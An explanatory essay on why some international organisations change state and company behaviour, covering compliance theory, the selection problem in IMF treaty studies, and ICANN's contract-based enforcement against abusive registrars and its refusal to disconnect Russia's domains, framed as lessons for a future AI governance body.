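# What makes international organisations effective: lessons from ICANN, the IMF and the WTO for an AI governance body

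## How an organisation without an army gets its rules followed

International organisations are standing bodies that set or apply rules across national borders. Hardly any have armed forces of their own. The United Nations Security Council can authorise military action, but member states supply the troops. Most organisations have only a staff, a budget and a founding document. Some still change what governments and companies do, while others have little effect. The reasons for this difference matter to anyone designing a new organisation, such as an AI body that would set or enforce rules on advanced AI.

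The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), founded in 1998, coordinates the internet's domain names, including the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. It is a non-profit corporation under Californian law and has no member states. Governments advise it, and its rules bind companies through contracts they have signed with it.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is based on a treaty that took effect in December 1945 and now has about 190 member states. It lends to members that cannot pay their foreign bills and reviews the economic policies of all members. Governments agreed in 1994 to create the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in January 1995. It has more than 160 members, administers the agreements that limit tariffs and other trade barriers, and provides panels that rule on members' complaints against each other. Both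 are treaty bodies whose obligations fall on governments and reach companies only through what those governments do.

ICANN, the IMF and the WTO each have at least one lever, meaning something an organisation can give, withhold or publish that changes what a state or company gains from obeying its rules. It is hard to establish whether a lever changes behaviour, because a state may follow a rule for its own reasons.

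### Obeying a rule and being changed by it

Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whatever caused it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcomes that the organisation or its rules caused. States can comply fully with a rule that has no effect. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) imagines a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Both would comply fully, but the treaty would change nothing because neither had any thought of invading.

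A rule can fail even when members follow it. The members of the international whaling convention kept within the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, mention the case as a warning, but they still think compliance is a fair first approximation to effectiveness, since governments usually write a rule in the hope that following it will help.

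The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the rule requires. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call this the rule's depth, meaning how far states must depart from what they would have done anyway. The Iceland–Lesotho treaty has a depth of zero. For a tariff agreement, depth is the difference between the tariff it allows and the one that would exist without it. Nobody can observe the tariff that would exist without the agreement, so they suggest using the tariff on the day of signing or a projection of the trend up to then, and admit that both are crude.

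An example shows why the depth of a treaty's demands matters. Suppose countries have no plans to cut a certain pollutant. One treaty asks its members for a 2 per cent cut, and every member delivers it. Another asks for a 50 per cent cut, and its members get only halfway. The second treaty has much worse compliance, but it removes more than ten times as much pollution.

### The selection problem

States choose which rules to accept, and those that join an organisation or accept a rule may already have been likely to follow it. This selection problem affects nearly all research on international organisations. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, explains it with a badly run drug trial, in which doctors let sick and healthy people decide whether to take a new drug and then compare the health of those who took it with that of those who didn't. Most of the sick will have taken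 the drug and most of the healthy will have declined it, so any difference in health will mainly reflect who was already ill. Medical researchers avoid this by assigning patients at random, but nobody can assign treaties to countries that way.

IMF members that accept Article VIII of the fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as paying a foreign supplier for imports. Using records for up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, von Stein found that states that had accepted the article restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years (about 26 per cent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76 per cent) for states that had not. Taken at face value, the promise cuts the share of country-years with restrictions by 50 percentage points.

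The timing undermines that reading. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signature, partly because the IMF presses members to remove restrictions before it urges them to sign. Once von Stein had controlled for economic conditions and other measurable factors, states in the last four years before signing behaved no differently from states that had already signed. Her statistical model also allowed for unmeasured traits, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. She concluded that the legal promise itself did little to constrain states.

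Beth Simmons's 2000 study of Article VIII had put the effect at up to 27 percentage points. In a reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that treaties screen, but argue that they can also constrain. Ratifying takes political effort, so mostly governments that intend to comply will do it. Once they have ratified, their reputation is at stake, and they will try harder than an uncommitted government to avoid restrictions in a bad year. A state that changes its policies before signing may even be doing so because of the treaty, in which case the early fall in restrictions should count as part of the treaty's effect.

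Simmons and Hopkins also raised statistical objections that bear on the size of the effect. Von Stein's model still gave an effect of about 13 points, and they traced much of the gap between that and the original 27 to other modelling choices, chiefly how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they held those choices fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from 16 to 13 points for countries one year past their last restriction. When they compared signatories with very similar non-signatories, they got effects near the original figure, and the fall before signing almost disappeared, going only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent.

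The two sides agree on the raw comparison but disagree about whether the promise did a little or a fair amount. Even 27 points is only about half of the 50-point gap between signatories and the rest. A similar discount is sensible whenever an organisation points to its members' good behaviour.

### Help or penalties

If selection can explain much of what looks like obedience, it also matters for how an organisation should treat members that disobey, which is the subject of the best-known dispute in the field.

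Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They acknowledge that statistics could prove neither this nor the opposite view, that states break agreements whenever it benefits them. They give three practical reasons for their assumption. Officials have little time, and following a settled rule takes less effort than reconsidering every month whether it still suits them. Governments negotiate treaties for years and shape them to their interests before signing. And lawyers, ministers and civil servants mostly believe that treaties are binding.

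On this view deliberate cheating is rare, and most breaches have other causes. Treaty language is often unclear. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner, banned import quotas, so under President Nixon American trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. It was debatable whether this broke the rule. Some governments lack the means to comply. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, and most of those that didn't report were developing countries without the expertise to collect the data. Some changes also take years, which is why the IMF's treaty allowed for a transition period from the start.

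Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend better procedures for settling disputes about what rules mean, money and technical help for those who need it, and openness about who is doing what. They add steady diplomatic pressure, which removes a government's excuses one at a time until it must either conform or defy the rule openly. They would reserve coercive sanctions for "egregious cases". Their example of diplomatic pressure is the dispute over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The United States complained for years, but it kept to the treaty throughout and never seriously considered leaving it. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States had also used some leverage, though, by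 making progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome.

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with international agreements, but dispute the conclusions drawn from this. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, not realising that her orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States similarly avoid signing agreements they expect to break, so a good compliance record with few penalties may only mean that governments have limited themselves to rules that are easy to follow.

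In a simple model, two countries each have tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other suspends its own cuts for a set number of periods. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. A threat of two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to suspend forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs, but deeper cuts require stronger threats wherever each side would gain by cheating while the other complies.

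Downs and colleagues draw their evidence from treaties that others count as successes. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where commitments did deepen, penalties also grew stronger. Under GATT an accused government could block retaliation, but the WTO's founders removed that veto. Downs and colleagues also find many breaches that confusion or poverty cannot explain. For example, the naval treaty that the great powers signed at Washington in the 1920s capped converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed about 36,000.

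Downs and colleagues set aside three arms agreements from the end of the Cold War that made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. They do so because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. That is reasonable, but it removes the best counterexamples to their case. They concede that deep, strongly enforced agreements are too rare for a proper statistical comparison, and that showing how compliance figures might mislead falls well short of showing that penalties work.

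Both papers discuss oil tankers but explain the case differently. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oily water a tanker could discharge at sea. Inspectors could hardly ever catch a captain in mid-ocean, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the UN shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization, changed the rule to require new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the ballast water. Compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that port officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues reply that those officials could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Because the new rule made breaches both easier to detect and more expensive, the case cannot show which change raised compliance.

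Much of the disagreement is about how many breaches happen because a government lacks the means to comply, as when a ministry has nobody to count chemicals, and how many happen because it profits from cheating. Threats won't fix the first kind, and training won't fix the second. Neither paper measures how common each kind is. But it follows from the argument about depth that the more a rule asks of states, the larger the share of breaches that will be of the profitable kind. A record of good compliance with easy rules is therefore poor evidence that states would comply with a demanding one.

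### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

Penalties can come from other states rather than from the organisation. In a 2008 book, Guzman described three kinds of pressure that states put on each other, which *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson 2009) sets out and criticises. Reciprocity means that other states stop complying in return. Retaliation means that they go further and punish the violator. Reputation means that they trust the violator less the next time it wants an agreement.

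Reciprocity works only where the threat to respond in kind is believable, and no government will mistreat its own citizens because another has mistreated theirs. Retaliation hurts the member that carries it out, while every member benefits when the rule is restored, so each has reason to wait for another to act. Guzman's theory therefore relies mostly on reputation.

A state's reputation changes when its behaviour surprises other states. Guzman assumes that governments know roughly how burdensome compliance is for another state and have a view of how much burden it will accept to keep its word. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to honour any commitment with a burden of up to 60, and a state with a bad one to honour only those up to 20. If a commitment has a burden of 40, the trusted state loses standing by breaking it and the distrusted state gains standing by keeping it.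 At 90, everyone expects both to break it, so neither loses standing by doing so. When compliance is no burden, as with Iceland and Lesotho, neither kind of state gains standing by complying.

Reputation therefore acts "at the margin", in Guzman's phrase, and decides cases where the other considerations are nearly balanced. Thompson points out that the theory predicts states will break rules when security is at stake, when their reputation is already so bad that another breach hardly matters, and when their leaders do not expect to need anyone's trust. Some scholars also doubt that a state has one general reputation to lose.

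Thompson is more hopeful about retaliation because he thinks organisations can make it less harmful to the state that retaliates. A state that imposes sanctions loses business, and it is harmed again if other governments treat the sanctions as bullying. Suppose a breach does the injured state 50 units of harm, and imposing sanctions would do it 30 through lost trade. The state has reason to act, unless the anger of other governments would do it another 40. An organisation that publicly confirms the breach can prevent much of that anger, and so make a penalty likely without imposing one itself.

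### Four kinds of lever

The levers that an organisation can hold differ in who has to act for them to work.

A technical lever is control over a technical resource that others can't operate without. ICANN has such a lever through its role in the root zone, the list of top-level domains, because ordinary internet users can't reach a top-level domain that is missing from it. A monetary lever is money the organisation itself lends, pays or withholds. The IMF uses conditionality, which requires a government to carry out policy measures to receive each part of a loan. Chayes and Chayes note that the Fund settled whether it could attach such conditions by interpreting its own treaty, and they cite a 1952 decision. With either lever, the organisation can act alone, at least in principle.

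A reputational lever is public information about conduct that changes how others treat a state or company. The organisation only publishes the information, so the lever has no effect if nobody reacts. Morse (2025), in *Information Fragmentation and Global Governance in Hard Times*, describes supplying credible information as a core function of most international organisations, and one that lets outsiders enforce the rules. A bank that raises its charges after reading a critical report can enforce them as effectively as a government concerned about broken promises.

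A fourth way to get rules followed is authorised retaliation, which the members carry out themselves. When a state ignores a WTO ruling, the state that won the case may, with the WTO's permission, raise trade barriers against it. Because this threat backs the WTO's rulings, any account of why governments obey them has to separate its effect from that of reputation, which often gets the credit.

### A rough test

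One inequality ties most of this together. A state complies when its gain from breaking the rule is smaller than

p × q × L

where p is the chance that others detect the breach, q is the chance that someone then applies the penalty, and L is the size of the loss if they do. The product is the loss the state should expect on average. The idea is close to a condition in Downs and colleagues, who point out that a penalty has to match what the violator gains. How much the breach hurt the victim does not enter into it, and neither does fairness.

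Suppose a state would gain 100 by breaking a rule, with a 0.8 chance of being detected and a possible loss of 400. If the chance of a penalty after detection is 0.25, the expected loss is 80 and the state breaks the rule. If the chance is 0.5, the expected loss is 160 and it complies. The tipping point is a little above 0.31. The nominal penalty is four times the gain throughout, so the size of a treaty's penalty is little guide to whether states will comply unless one knows how often it is applied.

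| Situation | Gain from breach | p | q | L | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty seldom applied | 100 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 400 | 80 | Breaks the rule |
| Penalty applied half the time | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 400 | 160 | Complies |
| Same penalty, deeper rule | 200 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 400 | 160 | Breaks the rule |
| Certain penalty, easy exit | 100 | 0.8 | 1 | 110 | 88 | Breaks the rule |

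The deeper rule in the table illustrates the orchestra story with numbers. Enforcement has not changed, but the rule now requires more, the gain from ignoring it has doubled, and the same penalty is no longer enough to secure compliance.

This simplified test assumes that a government is a single, calculating decision-maker that knows its own odds, and it ignores cases where a ministry wants to comply but cannot. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could put figures on such quantities for a real treaty. The test still helps locate a weakness, because inspectors raise p, a credible threat to act raises q, and a bigger loan or a more valuable market raises L. Strengthening one of them achieves little if another is close to zero.

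The last row of the table depends on the exit option, which is the best a state or company can do if it leaves or bypasses the organisation. This option puts a ceiling on L, since a member can leave rather than accept a penalty worse than leaving. In the example, the state would lose 110 by leaving. Even a penalty that follows every detected breach then produces an expected loss of only 88, and the state breaks the rule. Leaving is often legal. Chayes and Chayes point to withdrawal clauses in major arms treaties and observe that a state which uses one violates nothing, although it may weaken the arrangement it leaves. The ceiling also differs between members. A government that no one else will lend to has a poor alternative to the IMF, while one that can borrow cheaply on the markets can ignore the Fund's loan conditions.

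## ICANN and the domain-name industry: control of the root backed by contracts

A company that sells internet domain names has a much worse alternative to ICANN than a government that can borrow on the markets has to the IMF. If the company breaks with ICANN, most people can't reach the names it sells, because of how computers look them up.

### One list and three layers of contract

Computers find each other on the internet by numerical address. When someone types www.example.com into a browser, their device sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server, which holds a copy of the root zone. The root server has no addresses for individual websites, so it returns the addresses of the servers for .com. The resolver queries one of those and gets the addresses of the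 servers for example.com, which supply the address of the machine hosting the website. Resolvers store these answers for hours or days, so most lookups never reach the root.

This works only if everybody uses the same list. Suppose two rival root zones each contained a .shop, run by different companies. An email to someone at books.shop could reach either of two businesses, depending on which root the sender's resolver used. No international rule obliges the people who run resolvers to use the root zone that ICANN coordinates, and several groups have set up alternatives. Few people use them, because a name is of little use to its owner if most of the world can't reach it.

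A company that wants to run a new generic top-level domain therefore needs an entry in this root zone, and ICANN approves the entry only after the company has signed a registry agreement. Under that agreement, the registry may sell names only through registrars that ICANN has accredited. To be accredited, a registrar must sign a second contract, the Registrar Accreditation Agreement, which lists terms it must include in its contracts with customers. Older generic domains such as .com work in much the same way, while country-code domains such as .fr are mostly outside these contracts. By controlling a list of roughly 1,400 entries, ICANN thus shapes the terms on which people hold more than 200 million generic names.

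ICANN can enforce a contract by moving a failing registry's top-level domain to another operator, or a failing registrar's customers to another registrar. The company loses its business, but customers keep their domain names. Deleting the top-level domain from the root would cut off every website and email address under it, including those of people who had done nothing wrong. Because a transfer harms few bystanders, it raises the chance that a detected breach leads to a penalty, which is q in the p × q × L test.

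### Rulings that registrars carry out

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) has relied on these contracts since 1999. ICANN adopted it to deal with cybersquatting, which means registering other people's trademarks as domain names. Every registrar has to include the policy in its contracts with customers, so anyone who buys a generic domain name accepts it in advance.

A trademark owner who objects to a domain name files a complaint with one of a few approved providers. The largest is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The registrar locks the name so that its holder can't move it, and a panel of one or three specialists decides the case from written submissions. The complainant has to prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name, and that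 the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith. A panel can cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant, but it can't award damages.

If the complainant wins, the registrar waits ten business days and then changes the record, unless the holder has gone to court in the meantime. The registrar can do this without the holder's cooperation. It has little reason to refuse, because its only stake in the name is a small yearly fee and it could lose its accreditation.

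Trademark owners filed 6,192 cases with WIPO in 2023 and 6,168 in 2024, including some under national versions of the policy. Complainants win more than nine in ten of the cases that WIPO panels decide, partly because owners tend to bring cases they expect to win and many domain holders never reply. As a result of these rulings, registrars take names away from their own customers thousands of times a year without anyone from ICANN getting involved.

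### The 2024 duties on phishing and malware

The contracts are harder to apply to phishing and malware than to trademark disputes, because the registrar, rather than a panel, has to weigh the evidence. It then has to act against a paying customer, often within hours.

The 2013 version of the registrars' contract required them to investigate reports of abuse. Under an amendment that took effect on 5 April 2024, a registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for Domain Name System (DNS) abuse must also promptly take the steps reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. Registries have a similar duty. This usually means suspending the domain name so that it stops working. If criminals have broken into a legitimate website, suspension would also hurt its owner, so a milder step may be appropriate.

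The contracts define DNS abuse narrowly. According to ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025), the term covers malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of the other four. Selling counterfeit handbags or hosting pirated films doesn't count as DNS abuse.

The companies bound by the rule voted for it, with 80 per cent approval from registries and 94 per cent from registrars, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee. The large majority suggests that most registrars expected the rule to change little for them, and so that its depth was small for the typical company. Its depth was considerable for a minority, but the amendment bound them too, and they could escape it only if they stopped selling generic names.

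The duty also covers only the reported domain, so a registrar that suspends one phishing site need not check other domains the same customer bought. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes ICANN's policy for generic domains, listed this as one of three priority gaps in its *DNS Abuse Small Team Report* (2025). A working group formed in January 2026 has since drafted rules on such checks, and CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* describes the consultation on them.

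### How a registrar loses its accreditation

Most investigations start with a complaint from outside. If the complaint falls within the contract, ICANN's compliance staff write to the registrar, set a deadline and ask for evidence of what the registrar did. They follow up with more letters and phone calls, and none of this is public. If the answers don't satisfy them, ICANN publishes a notice of breach, which normally gives the registrar 21 days to fix the breach. After that, ICANN can terminate the registrar's accreditation or suspend the registrar, which stops it from taking on new names for up to a year. Three serious breaches within twelve months are also grounds for termination.

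Trustname, an Estonian company that called itself "bulletproof", was the first registrar to go through this whole process over DNS abuse. The trade journalist Kevin Murphy (2026) reports in *“Bulletproof” registrar takes a bullet to the head* that it had fewer than 1,500 generic domain names. It promised on its website to act against a domain only in extreme cases, such as court orders from the United States, Estonia and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

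In February 2026, ICANN got Trustname to adopt a plan for handling abuse reports better. On 17 April, ICANN staff sent Trustname an inquiry about a new set of reports and gave it a week to reply. The reply didn't satisfy them, so they sent an escalated notice on 29 April and another letter on 27 May. ICANN issued a notice of breach on 10 June, 54 days after the first inquiry.

In *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, Jamie Hedlund (2026), who runs ICANN's compliance department, says that Trustname closed reports without investigating them because the sender used a free email service. In another case, Trustname had established that a domain existed only to spread malware, but still gave the customer up to three business days' warning and advised them to be "fully ready for domain migration". One of the neglected reports came from a UDRP provider, which had found a site impersonating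 it to collect personal data.

Trustname had until 1 July to put things right. Before then it received Hedlund's second *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), about sites that posed as banks and a tax agency. Trustname had suspended the sites several weeks after the first reports, and only after ICANN contacted it. It admitted that it had not acted promptly. A third notice followed on 16 July and a fourth on 26 August. ICANN terminated the contract the next day, with effect from 11 September, without ever suspending Trustname.

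Trustname's termination did its customers little harm. NetBeacon Institute's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) explains that ICANN moves all the generic names to another registrar, at no extra cost to the holders and with the same expiry dates. The institute, which the .org registry founded to combat DNS abuse, regards the case as proof that the amendments "have teeth".

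Enforcement was slow, with nearly five months between the April inquiry and Trustname's loss of accreditation. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* cites ICANN data showing that the share of Trustname's domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7 per cent in January to about 10 per cent in August, while the company was supposedly improving. The threat of termination didn't deter Trustname, which advertised its reluctance to act. Its removal also doesn't show that ICANN would do the same to a registrar with millions of customers, because Trustname was so small.

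### Many investigations and few public penalties

On 2 June 2026 ICANN published figures for the first two years of the new duties, which the registrar NiceNIC summarises in *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480. About 66 per cent led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse, and another 8 per cent led to steps that disrupted it. More than 25,000 abusive domains were out of action as a direct result.

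Public notices of breach were far rarer. In ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026), a transcript of a staff briefing, Leticia Castillo reports 463 investigations under these duties between April 2024 and early December 2025, and four notices. The ratio was similar across all of ICANN's rules, with 22 public notices from 3,919 enforcement actions.

Castillo's explanation is that companies fix most problems in the private phase. If the threat of losing accreditation works, ICANN should seldom have to carry it out, which fits this explanation. But a regulator that avoids confrontation would produce the same ratio. Until August 2026 no registrar had lost its accreditation over DNS abuse, so for more than two years companies had to guess whether ICANN would go that far. They did know that it could terminate a contract, because by then its staff had issued 18 breach notices that included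 faults in the lookup service for domain registration data, and eight of those cases had ended in termination.

Because ICANN first investigates registrars in private, customers and business partners don't learn which ones are under investigation and can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. ICANN therefore puts little reputational pressure on registrars until it is close to using its technical control.

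The number of terminations is a poor measure of abuse. Hedlund's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) records that ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, mainly over unpaid accreditation fees. Murphy found that none of the eleven had any generic names left. Seven belonged to the same American owner and had lost all their domains in 2024. The other four were Chinese companies, and ICANN had opened files on their unpaid fees three or four years earlier. Removing the eleven was an overdue administrative task. The pattern was similar in 2025. ICANN's *2025 Enforcement Reasons for Registrars and Registries* lists eight terminations, no suspensions and ten breach notices, of which seven cited fees and two cited a failure to act on DNS abuse.

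Detection is probably the weakest part of the system. Between July 2025 and June 2026, ICANN closed 97 per cent of abuse complaints as invalid and sent about 40 a month on to registrars. Many complaints concern matters outside the contracts or lack evidence, and some arrive before the registrar has had time to act. Castillo mentions a group that sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN on the same day. Even with better complaints, ICANN would mostly see only the abuse that somebody reported. Its staff have drawn up a plan to choose companies for review themselves, using indicators of abuse. Under ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), one measure of success would be whether reported domains stay online for less time.

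### Two measurements of the effect

The 25,000 domains are a small part of the problem. The DNS Research Federation, a non-profit research group, processes about 10,000 reports of phishing and malware a day. The two-year total of 25,000 therefore equals roughly two and a half days of its reports, though many of those reports concern the same domains. If the amendments made a large difference, it was by changing how companies handle cases that never reach ICANN.

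The federation has tried to measure this by taking reports from several public and commercial lists of harmful sites and checking whether the registry or registrar has disabled each domain. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the share disabled within 24 hours rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the share disabled within seven days rose from 20 to about 55 per cent. The 24-hour figure matters more to potential victims, because most attacks last no longer than a day and some last only two hours.

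The NetBeacon Institute's figures look far better, but the two organisations count different things. NetBeacon's monthly averages, as the federation reports them, show action on 80 to 90 per cent of domains within 30 days.

| | DNS Research Federation | NetBeacon Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 24 hours or 7 days | 30 days |
| Repeated reports of one domain | Counted again each day | Counted once in 30 days |
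| Whose action counts | Registries and registrars | Also hosting companies and others |
| Data begin | September 2024 | May 2022 |
| Share acted on | 20% in 24 hours, about 55% in 7 days (May 2025) | 80–90% |

Suppose one phishing domain appears on the lists four days in a row, and the registrar suspends it a few hours after the fourth report. The federation counts four reports, only one of which led to action within 24 hours, so its 24-hour rate is 25 per cent. NetBeacon counts one domain and a rate of 100 per cent. If a hosting company deletes a fake login page but the domain keeps working, NetBeacon can count this as a success, while the federation counts it as a failure.

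Both methods are defensible, but the federation's comes closer to measuring what the amendments require, which is prompt action by registries and registrars. However, it counts a domain again for each day on which a new report arrives, so the slowest cases weigh most heavily in its average. It also counts a domain that has simply expired as dealt with, which makes the figures for longer periods look better than they should. NetBeacon's method better measures whether a harmful site eventually goes away, regardless of who removes it.

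The federation's figures can't show what the amendments caused, because they start in September 2024, five months after the new duties took effect. The rise could be a delayed response to the rule or part of an earlier trend. NetBeacon's data cover the earlier period. SIDN, the Dutch registry for .nl, also gives a before-and-after figure in *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* (2025), where the share of reports that led to successful action rises from 84 per cent to 94 per cent by the end of 2024.

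The rise after the rule took effect doesn't prove that the rule caused it. Criminals may have moved to sites that are easier to take down, hosting companies may have become quicker to act, or the criteria for inclusion on the lists may have changed. A new European cybersecurity law, which the federation wants to study separately, was also putting pressure on some of the same companies.

Comparing domains covered by ICANN's anti-abuse amendments with country-code domains, which the amendments don't cover, could help show their effect. But a comparison with .nl would partly compare one anti-abuse policy with another, because SIDN introduced similar rules there and reports similarly good results. ICANN's own case files can't show the effect across the whole market either. According to the GAC briefing, ICANN's board told governments that compliance staff see only the abuse that comes up in their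 cases.

The best evidence of an effect comes from the registry for .top, a domain with a reputation for abuse. In July 2024 ICANN sent it the first breach notice under the new duties. According to ICANN staff, the registry then installed new systems that found and dealt with more than 450,000 malicious domains within a few months, about eighteen times as many as all of ICANN's investigations dealt with directly in two years. Auditors later checked the processes it had changed and found no deficiencies. The DNS Research Federation also lists .top among the registries whose 24-hour rate improved most, by 45 per cent. This sequence makes it likely that the threat to the contract changed the company's behaviour. The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole, because .xyz is also among the most improved and its registry had received no public breach notice under these duties.

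## ICANN and governments: why it would not disconnect Russia

ICANN could threaten the .top registry because the company had signed a contract and stood to lose its business. ICANN has no comparable contract with the registry for .ru, Russia's country-code domain. In 2022 Ukraine nevertheless asked ICANN to cut Russia off.

### The request and the reply

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister Mykhailo Fedorov wrote to Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive. The domain blogger Zournas (2022), in *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!*, reprints their exchange. Fedorov asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic counterpart) and .su (which dates from the Soviet Union). He also asked it to help revoke these domains' SSL certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine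 site, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that propaganda websites had made Russia's atrocities possible, and that without them people would turn to more reliable sources. He said he would separately ask RIPE NCC, which allocates numerical internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

Marby refused on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. He added that other companies issued the certificates and independent operators ran the root servers. His point about the servers was incomplete, because the address Fedorov listed belongs to a root server that ICANN itself runs, with copies in many countries. ICANN could probably have switched off the Russian copies, but resolvers would have queried others.

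RIPE NCC also declined. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* judged that most people involved in ICANN supported the refusal. There was also precedent for it, since neither ICANN nor the US government had revoked a country's domain during the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, the former Yugoslavia, Libya or Sudan, according to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*. Some Ukrainians were bitter about the response. *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation’s access* (Teelucksingh, 2022) quotes a message from Kyiv in which Oksana Prykhodko wrote that Elon Musk had sent satellite terminals for the shelters, while ICANN and RIPE NCC had given no real support.

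### Authority, harm and the risk of a split

Marby's letter and the commentary on it mix three reasons for refusing, which do not depend on each other.

One reason is that no policy authorised ICANN to disconnect Russia. ICANN mostly checks that a request to change a country-code domain's entry comes from the right people in that country. David Olive, an ICANN vice-president, told the organisation's community leaders this in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (Olive 2022), adding that the daily running of such domains is a local responsibility.

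Another reason is the harm to ordinary users. Deleting .ru would have broken email and websites for everyone with a .ru name, including the government's opponents. *More than Names and Numbers?* (Lischewski 2022) reports that many experts at the time thought disconnection would leave Russians with little except state propaganda. That overstates the effect of deleting .ru, because Russians could still have opened foreign sites under .com or .org. Losing their numerical addresses, which RIPE NCC managed, would have isolated them far more. Deletion would also have done little to stop propaganda inside Russia, where networks were already under orders to use a state-run copy of the naming system that could have kept .ru working.

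The last reason was how other governments might react. Marby warned that disconnecting Russia would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. Lischewski cites a commentator who thought that agreeing to do it would have been "institutional suicide" for ICANN. Some feared that authoritarian states would split off their own parts of the internet, and others that Russia would renew its calls to hand ICANN's work to a United Nations body.

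### Why the lever is weakest against states

A country-code domain exists because its two-letter code appears in ISO 3166-1, a list of country codes kept by the International Organization for Standardization, whereas a generic domain rests on a contract with ICANN. ICANN follows the ISO list so that it does not have to decide what counts as a country.

| | Generic domain (.top) | Country-code domain (.ru) |
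|---|---|---|
| Basis of the entry in the root zone | Application and contract | Code on the ISO list and a request from the country |
| Who sets the rules for registrars | ICANN | The registry or its government |
| Payments to ICANN | Required by contract | Voluntary |
| Usual route to losing the domain | Breach of contract | ISO withdraws the code |

ICANN can also take a country-code domain away from a manager that has seriously misbehaved in running it. But the Russian government's invasion was not misconduct by the registry, and even if ICANN used this power, it would give .ru to a new manager rather than delete the domain.

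ICANN has no financial leverage either. Murphy (2025) reports that a new scale of contributions would raise $4.7 million from 306 country-code domains if all of them paid. In the most recent year with figures, 109 of them paid a total of $2.1 million, and Russia's registry was among those that had reduced or ended their payments.

The Soviet Union's domain, .su, shows how little room these rules leave ICANN to remove a domain, even when the country no longer exists. It still has more than 100,000 names. In September 2022 ICANN's board adopted a policy for retiring country-code domains, under which the registry receives a formal notice and then has at most ten years to close, according to *Retirement of a Country-code Top-level Domain (ccTLD)* by IANA, the part of ICANN's work that maintains the root zone's records. Asked about .su in March 2025, ICANN's new chief executive, Kurt Lindqvist,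 said that talks with its managers had gone on for "many, many years" but that ICANN had sent no notice and had no timeline for one, according to Murphy (2025), *“No timeline” to retire Soviet Union from the DNS*.

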